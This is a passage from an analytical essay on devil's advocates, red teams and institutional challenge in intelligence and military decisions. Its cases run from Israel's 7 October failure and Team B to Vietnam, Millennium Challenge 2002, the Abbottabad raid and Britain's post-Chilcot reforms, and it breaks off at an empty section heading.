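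Aman's military hierarchy caused problems at its lower levels. Bar-Joseph writes that about two months before the attack, a section head in the Gaza Division's intelligence staff noticed how closely Hamas's training resembled Jericho Wall. The division's chief intelligence officer did not take the idea of a broad attack seriously, and did not mention it when Halevi toured the division a month later. Almost exactly the same thing had happened to Lieutenant Siman-Tov's paper in 1973.

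The Revision Department could get round this obstacle, but mainly for its own opinions. It could have taken up V's warning, or the section head's, and sent it to the top in one of its own papers. This was probably the most useful thing it could have done, since the junior officers had the best evidence and the department had the best access. But someone would have had to tell the department about the warnings in time, and V's emails were not widely circulated. Hanauer and Connell suspect that the department reached a good judgment partly because it worked apart from the other analysts, and that this separation then made its judgment easier to ignore.

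### What a warning is worth

*Bringing Politics Back In* says that devil's advocates "have been tried repeatedly and have failed again and again". A common explanation is that they are usually wrong. An office whose job is to disagree will warn of many things that never happen, and people eventually stop reading its papers.

Suppose the chance of an attack in a given month is 5 percent. A devil's advocate who objects to everything will warn of an attack every month. The warning carries no information, because it comes whether or not an attack is likely, so the chance stays at 5 percent.

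Another devil's advocate is fallible but has some judgment. They warn in 60 percent of the months in which an attack is really coming and in 15 percent of the months in which it isn't. Imagine 1,000 such months. Attacks come in 50 of them, and the devil's advocate warns before 30 of those. In the 950 quiet months they warn about 142 times. So there are about 172 warnings, of which 30 are correct:

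chance of attack after a warning = 30 ÷ 172 ≈ 17 percent

These warnings are wrong about five times in six. Whether to act on one depends on what precautions cost. If they would prevent the whole loss and cost a tenth as much as the loss, they are worth taking whenever the chance of attack is above 10 percent. A sensible government should therefore act on one of these warnings, which has about a 17 percent chance of being right, even though it expects the warning to be false, but it should do nothing if the chance is only 5 percent.

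If an attack the government hasn't prepared for counts as a loss of 100, and a month of precautions as a loss of 10, a government that never takes precautions loses 5,000 over the 1,000 months. One that takes them every month loses 10,000. A government that takes them only after a warning loses about 3,700, of which about 1,700 comes from precautions and 2,000 from the 20 attacks that come without a warning. So a devil's advocate who is nearly always wrong still cuts the total loss by about a quarter compared with never taking precautions.

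A useful devil's advocate and a useless one can therefore both be wrong most of the time, but the useful one warns more often when the danger is real. Checking whether the Revision Department does so would require a full record of its warnings, covering quiet months as well as attacks, which it has never published. The 60 and 15 percent are invented, and the department's real figures might be much better or worse.

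The example does show why people might stop reading warnings even from a useful office. There is a better than one-in-three chance that its next five warnings will all be false, and after five false alarms a busy general could easily conclude that the sixth warning isn't worth reading. A simple tally may also count correct warnings as mistakes, as it would if Sinwar did call off an attack in September because he saw the reinforcements.

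The effect of a warning also depends on the listener's initial estimate. Someone who begins at 1 percent instead of 5 will reach only about 4 percent after the same warning, and will reasonably do nothing. Someone who begins at zero will stay at zero. Intelligence officials in the Gaza Division were convinced that there was "no chance" of a major ground attack, and on that view no warning about Hamas's motives could have justified sending even one extra battalion. To persuade people who hold such a view, a devil's advocate first has to show them that an attack is possible. Playing out Jericho Wall would have been most useful for this purpose.

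The department head made the same argument four times in a week, but a listener should count that as one warning, because repetition adds little evidence. A second warning from someone with different evidence adds more. If V's reports had been as reliable as the warnings in the example and independent of the department's, the two together would have raised the chance from 5 percent to about 46 percent.

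Precautions are harder to sustain when a warning has no date, because an army that has to be ready for an attack "soon" may have to stay ready for months. That also gives a devil's advocate a reason to propose measures that take little effort. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond on 7 October, later said that an hour's notice would have been enough for him to put the villages' security squads on alert, close the roads and get his soldiers outside with their equipment. A 4 percent chance of disaster easily justifies losing one night's sleep to take those steps on a doubtful report.

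### Preparing without a better forecast

The methods discussed so far are meant to correct what leaders believe, which psychologists call debiasing. The other possibility is to leave those beliefs alone and arrange things so that a mistake does less damage.

Dayan did this in 1973. Bar-Joseph recounts that on 24 September Dayan heard at a General Staff meeting that Syria's build-up threatened Israeli villages on the Golan Heights, and replied that losing even two or three of them would be an unprecedented catastrophe. The army began to reinforce the Heights at once. A few days later Dayan compared the fronts. Egypt was an enemy, he said, but the Suez Canal and the desert lay in its way and there were no villages to capture. There were villages near Jordan, but Jordan posed no threat. The Syrian front had both villages and an enemy, with no serious obstacle between them, so it worried him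 almost constantly. When the war began, Israel had 188 tanks on the Golan instead of the usual 77, although Aman had continued to rate war as unlikely until almost the last moment.

Bar-Joseph applies the same reasoning to Gaza. Hamas regularly practised capturing Israeli villages, and the villages were so close to the fence that the army would have almost no time to react to an attack. He argues that the army therefore had to defend them properly, whatever its analysts thought Hamas intended. Some officers have said they expected an attack on one or two villages at most. Bar-Joseph does not accept this excuse, because by Dayan's standard even that would have been a catastrophe.

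Dayan's extra tanks were a safety margin, protection kept in case the forecast is wrong. Unlike a better forecast, which changes how likely an attack seems, a margin changes what happens if one comes. If the army in the example above could station a permanent guard for 3 a month instead of 10, the guard would be worth having at a 5 percent risk, even before any warning. Nobody would first have to convince others about what Hamas wanted.

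Three years after the attack, the Israeli army adopted much of this approach. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says* reports that Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir, presented the main conclusions of the army's investigations to a conference of senior commanders on 4 October 2026. The army will base its readiness on what enemies can do rather than on assessments of what they intend. It will plan for a surprise attack on several fronts at once, assuming that both deterrence and early warning may have failed. It has already more than doubled the forces assigned to readiness and reserve roles, and it will review its threat scenarios every six months. Zamir called the need to "expand our security margins" one of the greatest lessons of the attack.

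A margin still depends on an estimate of what the enemy can do, and in 2023 Israel got that wrong as well. Its intelligence officers thought Hamas could send at most a few dozen fighters across the border. Reviewing capabilities every six months could repeat that mistake, though training grounds and weapons are easier to observe than intentions.

People may also rely so heavily on a safety margin that they remove their other protections. The fence around Gaza cost over a billion dollars and carried sensors, cameras and remotely operated guns. In a 2016 simulation, a few dozen fighters had got through an earlier version. According to *Bringing Politics Back In*, commanders were so confident in the new one that apparently nobody tested it. That confidence also led them to move troops away from the border, and Hamas disabled much of the fence's equipment with cheap drones.

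The army's conclusions also call for more offensive operations to stop serious threats from developing, which carries a different risk. If the enemy never intended to attack, extra soldiers guarding a village do little harm apart from their cost, but a preventive strike starts an unnecessary fight. A strike is itself an escalation, and the case for it depends on the kind of judgment about intentions that the army has stopped trusting. Southern Command's officers proposed such a strike in September 2023. The proposal looks wise in hindsight, but a rule of striking whoever is able to attack would give Israel a reason to fight on several borders at once.

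The army also says it wants officers to question assumptions and raise concerns. Before the new conclusions appeared, dozens of Aman's reservists, some of them lieutenant colonels, had complained to the State Comptroller that this wasn't happening. Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* describes their letter, in which they wrote that their superiors had repeatedly silenced alternative views and that even after the attack no organised system ensured dissenters got a hearing. They asked for a critical oversight body within the army. Aman's Revision Department had been its official critic for about half a century, but the reservists evidently didn't think it was doing that job.

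Their complaint will matter just as much with larger margins. Guarding a quiet border is expensive, and after several calm years someone will propose moving the soldiers to where they seem more useful, as commanders did before October 2023. Anyone who objects will have no attack to cite and will need superiors who are willing to listen.

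## Rival teams and red cells in American intelligence

American intelligence agencies also failed to foresee the October 1973 war. On 6 October, the day Egypt and Syria attacked, the CIA wrote in its daily bulletin that neither side seemed bent on starting a war, and that a military adventure would be "suicidal" for Syria's president. William Colby had become director of central intelligence about a month earlier, which put him in charge of the CIA and of coordinating the other agencies. Three weeks after the attack, he wrote to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that the agencies must somehow build into their analysis "an automatic challenge" to the consensus.

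### Why Colby got no devil's advocate

In June, Kissinger had asked Colby to avoid consensus language and bring out alternative interpretations. That autumn, Colby's staff observed that "everyone wants a challenge mechanism" and predicted that people would argue about the details.

Until that year, a Board of National Estimates had done part of what Colby wanted. It questioned every National Intelligence Estimate (a formal joint judgment by the agencies), and in practice one or more of its members played devil's advocate. Colby abolished the board's office in 1973 and gave its work to individual national intelligence officers, who had no staff of their own and relied on analysts whose main job was daily reporting.

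General Daniel Graham, one of Colby's deputies, started experimenting in January 1974, when he had one of his staff act as devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham thought the method would suit estimates that passed unanimously year after year. He suggested printing the dissent in an annex, labeled as artificial.

Colby's staff then asked the managers who would have to work with a permanent version, and most of them opposed it. Some said a devil's advocate drifts towards increasingly extreme positions because everyone knows the person is acting. One national intelligence officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary case that the agencies had no reason to believe. George Carver, who headed the national intelligence officers, thought such a case would confuse policymakers. In a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy", he added that majorities are sometimes wrong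 but that it was rash to assume they always are. Many managers preferred to rely on the ordinary arguments among drafters, branch chiefs and colleagues in other agencies.

Carver's point about majorities is true, but a devil's advocate is justified even if the majority is only occasionally wrong, as long as some of its mistakes would be very harmful. The worry about policymakers is more serious, since someone who receives two opposite cases, with no idea how likely either is, learns little. A former estimates official suggested addressing this by stating the main judgment as firmly as the evidence allows and adding a worst-case analysis only where an error would do serious harm.

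Ordinary argument had just failed to do the job. Richard Shryock, who led the agencies' inquiries into their own failures, said analysts suffered from preconceptions, a self-reinforcing consensus and too much attention to the latest reports. An analyst's colleagues would presumably have the same problems. Shryock wanted a challenger who came from outside and did not read all the current intelligence, though he too doubted that this required a new office.

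In a study finished in November 1974, the staff listed options ranging from an occasional consultant to an office as large as the whole national intelligence officer system. They noticed that the options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have a real effect. This is a good reason to be wary when the people being challenged fully approve of the procedure for challenging them.

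General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, proposed a compromise to Colby in February 1975. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate only when a joint paper was unusually important, made clearly controversial judgments, or would probably have serious consequences for the United States if it was wrong. The officer would follow the paper from beginning to end and also seek out real dissenters. Where a mistake could do very serious damage, Colby or the board of agency heads would also get a written report.

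Concentrating on damaging errors made sense, but Wilson's plan left the appointment of the devil's advocate to Carver, the idea's sharpest critic. It also applied only to formal joint papers, so it would not have covered a daily bulletin like the one of 6 October.

No record has come to light of Colby deciding anything about the plan. Israel's Revision Department received its mandate in the same year.

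### Team A and Team B

The next attempt came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders that believed the estimates understated the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. In August 1975 the board asked President Gerald Ford for a competitive analysis, in which two teams assess the same evidence separately so that their conclusions can be compared. Colby put the board off. It asked again the following spring, and Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

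The board had reason to complain. In 1964 the agencies had predicted that the Soviet Union would have between 400 and 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Even the US Air Force, usually the most pessimistic of the agencies, had guessed no higher than 900.

The main official account of the exercise is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). Team A consisted of the agencies' own analysts, who were already working on that year's estimate. Three B teams of outsiders each studied one question: how accurate Soviet missiles were, how well Soviet air defences would work against American bombers, and what the Soviet Union's strategic objectives were. The two sides wrote their drafts separately and then met for three formal confrontations.

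Both sides gave ground in the discussions of missiles and air defences, and the committee thought the outsiders had clearly made a constructive contribution. The two sides compromised little on Soviet objectives. The advisory board and Bush had agreed that the B team would write an alternative to parts of the 1976 estimate, but the team spent much of its effort attacking estimates from earlier years. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. Someone then leaked the B team's views to the press in a garbled and one-sided form.

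### Why the objectives team went wrong

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the objectives team. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists the others who attended on 18 August, including Paul Wolfowitz, later a deputy secretary of defence, and General Graham, who had promoted devil's advocates two years earlier. The Senate committee complained that the members represented only one segment of opinion and that this "predetermined" the outcome.

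In separate comments, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection. He argued that the purpose was to find out why the estimates had been misleading, so it was reasonable to choose people who disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962 might have used sceptics of the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that American officials had feared but that turned out not to exist. Moynihan had a point, since the managers of 1974 had said they preferred challengers who really held the opposing view. The choice of members also can't be the whole explanation, because the advisory board helped choose all three B teams.

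The team's instructions were also a problem. According to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), its mandate was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates implied. Nobody set up a team to find out whether they were more modest. Able advocates can make a good case for many things, so this team's case, like the warnings of a devil's advocate who predicts an attack every month, gave Bush very little evidence about Soviet aims.

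The biggest difference was probably how far evidence could settle each question. A missile's accuracy is a physical quantity, so analysts who begin with different hunches can narrow down the answer by studying the same test flights. Analysts had no similar way to measure what Soviet leaders ultimately wanted. A large missile force was consistent with a plan to fight and win a nuclear war, but also with a fear of falling behind the United States. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* quotes the arms control official Paul Warnke, who thought it should have been obvious that outsiders could not usefully analyse Soviet objectives independently, even if they could do so for capabilities.

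A one-sided team does more damage when the evidence is this inconclusive, because conclusions then depend mainly on what people already believed. For example, when American intelligence found no sign that the Soviet Union had developed a way to find submarines without listening for them, the objectives team regarded the lack of evidence as ominous, so almost nothing could have reassured it.

The Senate committee declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy, and Moynihan proposed judging each line of argument by how well it predicted events. By that standard the objectives team did badly:

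- It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984. The actual number was 235.
- It expected a mobile defence against ballistic missiles, which the Soviet Union never fielded.
- It saw no sign that the needs of the civilian economy were holding back Soviet strategic forces. In fact, Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending and kept it slow for years.
- It thought that within ten years the Soviet Union might expect enough military superiority to challenge the West's vital interests directly. Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament.

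The official estimates were also inaccurate. Every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. The agencies had guessed far too low in the 1960s, but they were already starting to guess too high by the time Team B arrived to correct them.

Team B had little effect on the estimates. Some of the CIA's wording about Soviet aims became more cautious, but most of the later changes that seemed to follow Team B's advice resulted from new evidence. Opinion in Washington changed much more. Moynihan noted in 1978 that the belief that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority had gone from "heresy to respectability" in about a year, though it is hard to know how much Team B contributed to this shift.

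Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "camouflage" for an attempt to force a bleaker estimate, and warned that such estimates could affect tens of billions of dollars of defence spending. Whatever the team's members intended, they supplied arguments for speeding up an arms race.

### The Red Cell, Iraq and a legal duty

The idea of a permanent challenger survived, but on a small scale. In 1977 the CIA created a Senior Review Panel of three people with long careers in government, the military and academia, and asked it to criticise major papers and suggest other conclusions. In 1982, nine years after Colby's letter to Kissinger, the panel considered whether to use devil's advocacy more systematically. It found that the technique had a mixed record and recommended trying it on one or two subjects.

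The CIA set up a group of contrarians within two days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, something Colby's staff had failed to do in over a year. According to Micah Zenko, excerpted by Isegoria, George Tenet, then the director of central intelligence, decided to form the group on the evening of 12 September, with the instruction, "Tell me things others don't". Senior analysts set it up the next morning as the CIA's Red Cell. Clement writes in the CIA's journal that the cell was small and drew mainly on the agency's own analysts. It began with terrorism and later covered most regions and subjects. Its papers were meant to provoke thought, and the CIA did not present them as its considered judgment.

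A disaster and a determined director overcame the old resistance, but the cell's design probably helped too. The cell was outside the main analytic offices, took up only selected issues and could not delay anyone's paper. It therefore resembled the options that managers had been most willing to accept in 1974, which their interviewers had thought least likely to make a difference.

The Red Cell was a year old when the agencies concluded in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found neither the weapons nor an active nuclear programme. Two declassified Red Cell reports from the week before the invasion concern the possibility that Saddam Hussein might go into exile. One is number 107, so the cell had produced about six reports a month. But it was free to write about anything, and had no particular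 obligation to test the belief on which the case for war depended.

The presidential commission that investigated the Iraq intelligence failure called in 2005 for groups "licensed to be troublesome". It added that they must take truly contrarian positions and not just harder-line ones, the flaw it saw in Team B. The alarming view of Iraq was already the consensus, so a panel like Pipes's, told to see whether the threat was worse than the agencies believed, would have pushed them further in the wrong direction.

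By then Congress had made alternative analysis a legal duty. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the agencies, and made the director responsible for ensuring that they conduct alternative analysis, "commonly referred to as 'red team analysis'", of the information and conclusions in their products. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007, requires individual papers to include alternative analysis "where appropriate". Under its fuller guidance, analysts should connect each alternative to their key assumptions or estimate its probability, and name signs that would show it becoming more likely.

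These rules apply to every analyst, so they reach much further than a devil's advocate with a small staff could. But they mostly govern how analysts produce objections. Readers don't have to answer an alternative or explain why they ignored it. The rules cover intelligence products, which are mainly about foreign countries, so they don't extend to a president's own plans.

### Did anyone check whether it worked?

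In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques* (2016), Artner, Girven and Bruce tried to find out what all this had changed. Structured techniques are step-by-step methods of analysis, such as listing and testing the assumptions behind a judgment, or working through several scenarios. They include devil's advocacy and the Team A/Team B format, which the CIA still taught despite the format's history.

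Working for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, they read three small sets of intelligence papers:

| Papers | Number read | Number with visible use of a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments posted in two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products posted in July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

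About a decade after Congress passed the law, 18 of the 63 papers visibly used a technique. The true share may be higher, because a brainstorming session, for example, may not show in the finished text. The papers that used techniques considered a wider range of outcomes. Many of the others were expert and useful, but they tended to forecast only that current trends would continue.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. Artner and colleagues describe their study as a pilot and warn that the sample can't represent the agencies' work as a whole. They also relied on their own judgment of quality. Analysts may have chosen the techniques for questions that were already open-ended, and ten of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios, so those papers would be expected to discuss more than one outcome. The study did not examine accuracy, so it can't show whether the extra outcomes were worth considering.

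In one CIA paper in the sample, analysts used the Team A/Team B format to argue for two different political futures for a country. The paper did not state whether they really disagreed or were only performing an exercise, which a policymaker would badly want to know. RAND's reviewers also doubted that senior officials would have the time or inclination to follow the reasoning behind several opposing outcomes if they were given no clear conclusion. The managers had raised much the same objection in 1974.

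Artner and colleagues interviewed staff at intelligence agencies in 2014 and found that none of the agencies routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or whether the techniques improved the analysis. The few earlier experiments had mixed results. Of two experiments in 2000, one found that structured testing of hypotheses made military analysts much more accurate, and the other found little effect. A 2004 experiment tested a method in which analysts list every plausible explanation and look for evidence against each. The method reduced people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only among participants with no professional background in intelligence.

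The techniques remain part of official practice. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) treat red team analysis and the directives as the established framework and propose adding probability forecasts to it. These forecasts could also help address the lack of measurement, since anyone can later score a numerical forecast against what happened.

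The institutions around the rules are in worse condition. *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (Myre, 2026) reports critics' view that President Donald Trump is dismantling much of what the government built after 2001. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that intelligence sharing across the government has slowed and at times stopped. *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (Intelligence Online, 2026) describes a CIA reluctant to lend staff to the National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates. The slowdown in sharing and the CIA's reluctance both make it harder for analysts in one agency to check another's work.

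Fear may do more damage than either. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that analysts are learning from firings and revoked security clearances that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent. Directive 203 does little to protect against this, because a frightened analyst can satisfy it by including an alternative that no one in power will mind.

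## Challenging a leader's own plan to use force

The rules on alternative analysis cover papers about other countries. When a president is considering bombing one of those countries, someone also needs to check whether the American plan will achieve what its planners expect. Critics of a plan have a harder job than critics of an estimate because they usually work for the person whose plan it is, and because a leader who drops a plan may have to disappoint allies, generals and voters who are already counting on it.

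### George Ball and Vietnam

In late 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were planning air strikes to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House until 1966, observed the planning. In *How Could Vietnam Happen*, Thomson (1968) recalls that some planners expected the North to ask for peace talks after six weeks of bombing. When someone at a meeting asked what would happen if it didn't, the answer was that four more weeks would be enough.

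George Ball, the State Department's second-ranking official, thought the policy would fail. In 1961 he had told Kennedy that if he sent troops to Vietnam, 300,000 men would be there within five years. Kennedy told him he was "just crazier than Hell", according to *Account of an unlikely return*. By the end of 1966 about 385,000 American troops were in South Vietnam.

In October 1964 Ball wrote a long memorandum attacking the assumptions behind the war and sent it to three senior colleagues. Johnson read it only early the next year, when sustained bombing was about to begin. Ball kept warning, respectfully, that the course was wrong, according to Time's *Pentagon Papers*. On 1 July 1965, when Johnson was deciding whether to send a large ground force, Ball wrote to him that no number of foreign troops could guarantee victory. He also predicted an escalation of commitment, in which the United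 States, once it had taken heavy casualties, could not stop without humiliation. Later that month, Johnson announced that he would raise the force to 125,000 men.

Ball had rank and access to the president, so his objections got much further than Lieutenant Siman-Tov's in Israel. Thomson blames their small effect on the "domestication of dissenters". Once Ball expressed doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. The arrangement allowed Ball to feel that he had fought for what was right and his colleagues to feel that they had given the case against escalation a full hearing. Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits that he himself enjoyed being called his White House boss's "favorite dove".

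Ball's dissent was authentic, but his colleagues treated it as a performance. He wrote in his memoirs that Johnson adopted the label of devil's advocate to give outsiders a harmless explanation if they heard of Ball's opposition. An organisation that is used to devil's advocates can easily discount a real opponent by treating him as one.

Ball also had few allies. Thomson describes an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials keep quiet on one issue so that people will still listen to them on the next. As Vietnam became more sensitive, senior generalists took over from the specialists, who were mostly pessimistic.

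This is one insider's impression, and Johnson may have listened to Ball and disagreed. Thomson concedes that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent. But the exchange about the six weeks of bombing suggests that a challenger could have demanded agreement, before the bombing began, on what result would count as failure. Without that agreement, the planners could respond to every disappointing result with more bombing.

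### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, a three-week war game that cost about $250 million. Its organisers wanted to try out "rapid decisive operations", a concept for using superior information to beat an enemy quickly. The game tested this way of fighting rather than a particular war plan, though the United States invaded Iraq the following March.

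Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, the enemy force, against Blue, the American force, in a 2002 war game set in the Persian Gulf. According to his report of 12 August, the US Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Blue sent Red a list of demands with a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper took this to be when an American attack would start. He tried twice to open talks, then struck first. Red had sent its most sensitive messages by courier to keep them off the air, and its control towers signalled to aircraft with lights. Red launched some of its attacks from commercial ships and defeated the American battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

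A retired navy officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the damage and listed major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper reports that the controllers based that number on the minimum Blue needed to carry on.

There was a reasonable case for refloating the fleet. The organisers had tied the game to live exercises on fixed dates, and stopping in the first few days would have wasted most of it. What they did next is harder to defend:

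- They changed the rules for night operations three times in as many days. Under one version, Red could not start a fight on land but Blue could.
- On 29 July the exercise director began giving orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, which left Van Riper in command of very little.
- The director refused to let Red use chemical weapons, although Van Riper says the character he was playing would have used them.
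- When Blue could not gather enough strength to attack four islands, the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender.
- Blue could not find Red's commander in the simulation, so from 5 August the script supplied his location every day until his planned death on the 9th.

Van Riper had lost his command and was hardly a neutral witness. But he rated how badly each restriction would spoil the evaluation, and rated several as minor. He also reported that a flaw in the simulation had hurt Blue by preventing its ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The navy officer removed every hit by such a missile, which saved one cruiser.

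The game's founding documents explain some of the trouble. One stated that the game was meant to "demonstrate and assess" the concept, which are different aims. If the side using a new concept loses in ten minutes, that is an important test result even though the demonstration has failed. Another document defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, which covers almost every outcome except abandoning it.

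Van Riper was free to produce a devastating objection, but he did not control what counted as the result. The organisers could have recorded the first defeat as a finding, refloated the ships, and played on with Red still free to win. The Pentagon released part of his report only in 2024, eleven years after Nate Jones, then at the National Security Archive, requested it. Jones thinks the findings foreshadowed the challenges of the Iraq war. They did in a general way, since cheap weapons and improvised tactics caused American forces great trouble there, but mostly on land and after the invasion had succeeded.

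### The compound in Abbottabad

By September 2010 the CIA had identified a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where it thought Osama bin Laden might be living. Admiral William McRaven, who led the military's Joint Special Operations Command, proposed flying commandos there by helicopter from their base in Afghanistan, 162 miles away. The compound stood near Pakistan's military academy and a few miles from an infantry battalion. If bin Laden wasn't there, the United States would have raided a stranger's house in a nuclear-armed country. McRaven and Nicholas Rasmussen, who handled counterterrorism on President Barack Obama's national security staff, described the planning in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole* (2021).

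Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, put the chance that bin Laden was inside the compound at 60 to 80 percent, though some of his officers gave lower odds, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Osama bin Laden's Death One Month Later*. Obama asked Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, to red-team the evidence. Leiter ran a separate organisation and reported to Obama in person at a meeting of the president's senior advisers. McRaven remembers Leiter putting the chance between 40 and 60 percent, while Bob Woodward, quoted in emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011), wrote that Leiter put it at about 40. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the reviewers mainly doubted that bin Laden would risk having so many visitors.

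When McRaven heard the 40 percent figure, he assumed the mission was off. At the final meeting on 28 April, Obama asked everyone for advice, including the staff in the back row, and left without announcing a decision. He approved the raid the next morning. Bin Laden was in the house, and the commandos killed him.

The raid's success doesn't prove the review wrong, because one case can't show whether 40 or 80 percent was the better calibrated estimate. The review may well have changed Obama's confidence, since he later said on television that he had regarded it as a "55/45 situation", which is below the CIA director's range. Whether it should also have changed his decision depends on the stakes. If a wasted raid would have done half as much harm as a successful one did good, the raid was worth launching at any chance of success above one in three, and even the reviewers' lowest figure supported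 going. If the harm and the good were equal, the threshold would be 50 percent, and at 40 percent Obama should have waited. Waiting also carried risks, because rising temperatures would soon have grounded the helicopters for about four months, and the secret might have leaked.

Other challenges changed the plan. McRaven had wondered whether his men could negotiate their way out if Pakistani forces surrounded the compound. Obama rejected the idea and told him to be ready to fight his way out. McRaven also decided in advance what he would do if the Pakistanis detected the helicopters, because he did not want to work that out in the middle of a crisis. If they were detected at the border, or a quarter or half of the way there, he would turn them back. From three-quarters of the way, they would go on. The rules for turning back were stopping conditions, which are results fixed in advance that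 oblige an organisation to halt or change course.

Secrecy kept many possible critics out. Rasmussen could bring in only one of his staff, leaving out ten or eleven others, and the head of the FBI learned of the plan very late. A secret operation can still get an outside review if the president wants one. In 1998 the Clinton administration used cruise missiles to destroy a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which it suspected of links to bin Laden and chemical weapons. Nobody in the government had seriously questioned what the factory was for, according to Skeptic's *Advocatus Diaboli*, a review of Micah Zenko's book on red teams.

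### Britain's duty to challenge

Unlike Obama, many leaders don't ask to be challenged. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Prime Minister Tony Blair was sincerely convinced of his case. He avoided cabinet meetings at which colleagues might have disputed it, and few of them objected when the cabinet did meet. The Ministry of Defence's *The Good Operation* (2018) summarises the main criticisms from Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into the war, which reported in July 2016. They include a tendency to groupthink, too little challenge, and poor planning for what would follow the fighting.

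*The Good Operation*, a handbook for officials who plan military operations, is also the ministry's attempt to do better. Built around a ten-part checklist, it covers whether anyone outside has tested the planners' assumptions and whether they have considered doing nothing. It advises planners to begin by assuming that a problem has no military solution, so that someone has to argue for one. It recommends red teams, war games and premortems, and gives every official a "duty to invite and offer challenge". It advises them to choose their moment, explain their reasoning, keep it short, and criticise the issue, not the person.

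This rule gives everyone, including junior staff, a duty to challenge but no power to delay a decision. The Better Government Initiative, a group of former senior officials, had wanted something stronger, a right to tell Parliament when ministers failed to consult their colleagues on major decisions. Civil Service World's *Iraq inquiry chair Sir John Chilcot calls on senior civil servants* reports that the cabinet secretary, Sir Jeremy Heywood, rejected the idea. Chilcot argued that officials are more willing to challenge ministers when their advice and any discussion of it are recorded than in an informal chat on the sofa.

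*Lessons still to be learned from the Chilcot Inquiry* (2017), a report by the House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee (PACAC), discussed the government's "culture of challenge". The government replied that it was "inconceivable" that it would now make a premeditated decision to send combat troops without a full and challenging discussion in the National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers (PACAC, 2018). In March 2018 it described its procedures as "Chilcot compliant". Less than three weeks later Britain joined air strikes on Syria after a chemical attack on the town of Douma, and The Tablet's *Did the May administration follow its own prescriptions in the aftermath* examined whether ministers had kept to their own rules. The council meets in secret, so it's hard for outsiders to tell whether ministers did, or whether officials have stopped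 any bad ideas since 2018.

### Multiple advocacy

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, thought leaders should rely less on assigned critics and more on the disagreements their officials already have. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he proposed that people who really favour different policies should argue for them in front of the president. He set three conditions. The advocates need comparable resources, including information, analytical staff and standing with the president. The president has to take part and monitor the process. And there must be enough time for debate.

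Officials rarely have equal resources, so George wanted a neutral manager, normally the national security adviser, to even these out. The manager would find an advocate for any serious option that lacked one, give weaker advocates more help, and arrange an independent check of the assumptions a plan depended on. To stay neutral, the manager should not also promote policies, speak for the government in public, or run operations.

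Under these rules, Ball would have had his own analysts, probably including some of the pessimistic specialists Thomson saw excluded. Someone other than the planners would have examined the six-week forecast. Johnson could still have chosen to escalate, but his advisers could not have counted an occasional speech by Ball as a full hearing.

I. M. Destler, another scholar of presidential decision-making, replied in the same journal that the scheme's formal debates would take up a president's time, and that a president also needs loyal officials to carry out decisions. Destler doubted that leaders would keep to a procedure that didn't suit them, and later compared the advisory process to a chameleon that takes its colour from the president's character. He also came to think that the national security adviser's job did not work, partly because its holders kept becoming advocates themselves.

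George answered that he had not proposed multiple advocacy for every decision. A president could save it for choices important enough to justify the delay and handle the rest in other ways. A decision to go to war would certainly qualify, and his answer meets the concern about delay fairly well. It is less help with a president who doesn't want a debate, because that president appoints the manager and can ignore the outcome.

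### What happens across many countries

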